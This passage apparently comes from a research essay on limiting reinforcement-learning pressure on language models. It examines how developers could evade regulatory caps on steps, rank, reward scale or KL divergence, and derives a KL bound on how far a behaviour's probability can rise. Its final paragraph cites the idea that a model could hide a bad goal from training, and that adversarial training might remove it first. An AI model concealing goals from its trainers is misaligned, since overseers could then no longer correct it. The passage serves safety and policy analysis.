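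These comparisons show how the behaviour changes across steps, checkpoints or training stages, but none relates it to displacement, sparsity, rank or KL divergence. Adding those measures to a single run would tell us little, because several of them tend to rise together as training continues. A better experiment would train copies of one model for the same number of steps but with different rewards or numbers of environments, then check which measure tracks the change in behaviour.

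### Budgets on training pressure

If a regulator defined "light" RL by a cap on steps, a developer could meet it by using larger batches. The developer could also sample many answers and train on the highest-reward ones with SFT, which selects for reward without any RL steps. Rescaling the weights would get around a cap on displacement, and using small adapters would meet a cap on rank or trained parameters.

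A minimum value for $\beta$ would not by itself limit the odds, because the odds formula depends only on the ratio of the reward difference to $\beta$. If the developer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, the exponent in the earlier example rises from 5 to 50.

A cap on the KL divergence itself gives a real guarantee. If a behaviour's probability rises from $p_0$ to $p$ on some prompt, the divergence over whole answers must be at least

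$$p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

however the weights moved and however many steps it took. For a behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000, this sets the following limits:

| Cap on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)$, in nats | Highest possible probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 3.9 | 50% |
| 9.2 | 100% |

A cap on divergence tight enough to help could also rule out ordinary training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on their two smaller models, five of the six GRPO runs had divergences above 1, although the figures may not be measured in exactly the same way.

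The guarantee covers only the prompts that were measured. If the cap applies to an average over those prompts, a behaviour could become certain on 1% of them while adding only 0.09 nats to the average. A developer could also do 100 separate training runs, each within the cap, and release the model with the highest reward. That choice also selects for reward, but no single run's divergence includes it.

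Any of these caps could also discourage useful training. Carlsmith suggests that adversarial training, which puts a model in situations where a bad goal would lower its reward, could remove such goals before the model understands its training well enough to hide them. Adversarial training uses steps and moves the policy as other RL does, so a developer near a cap might skip it.
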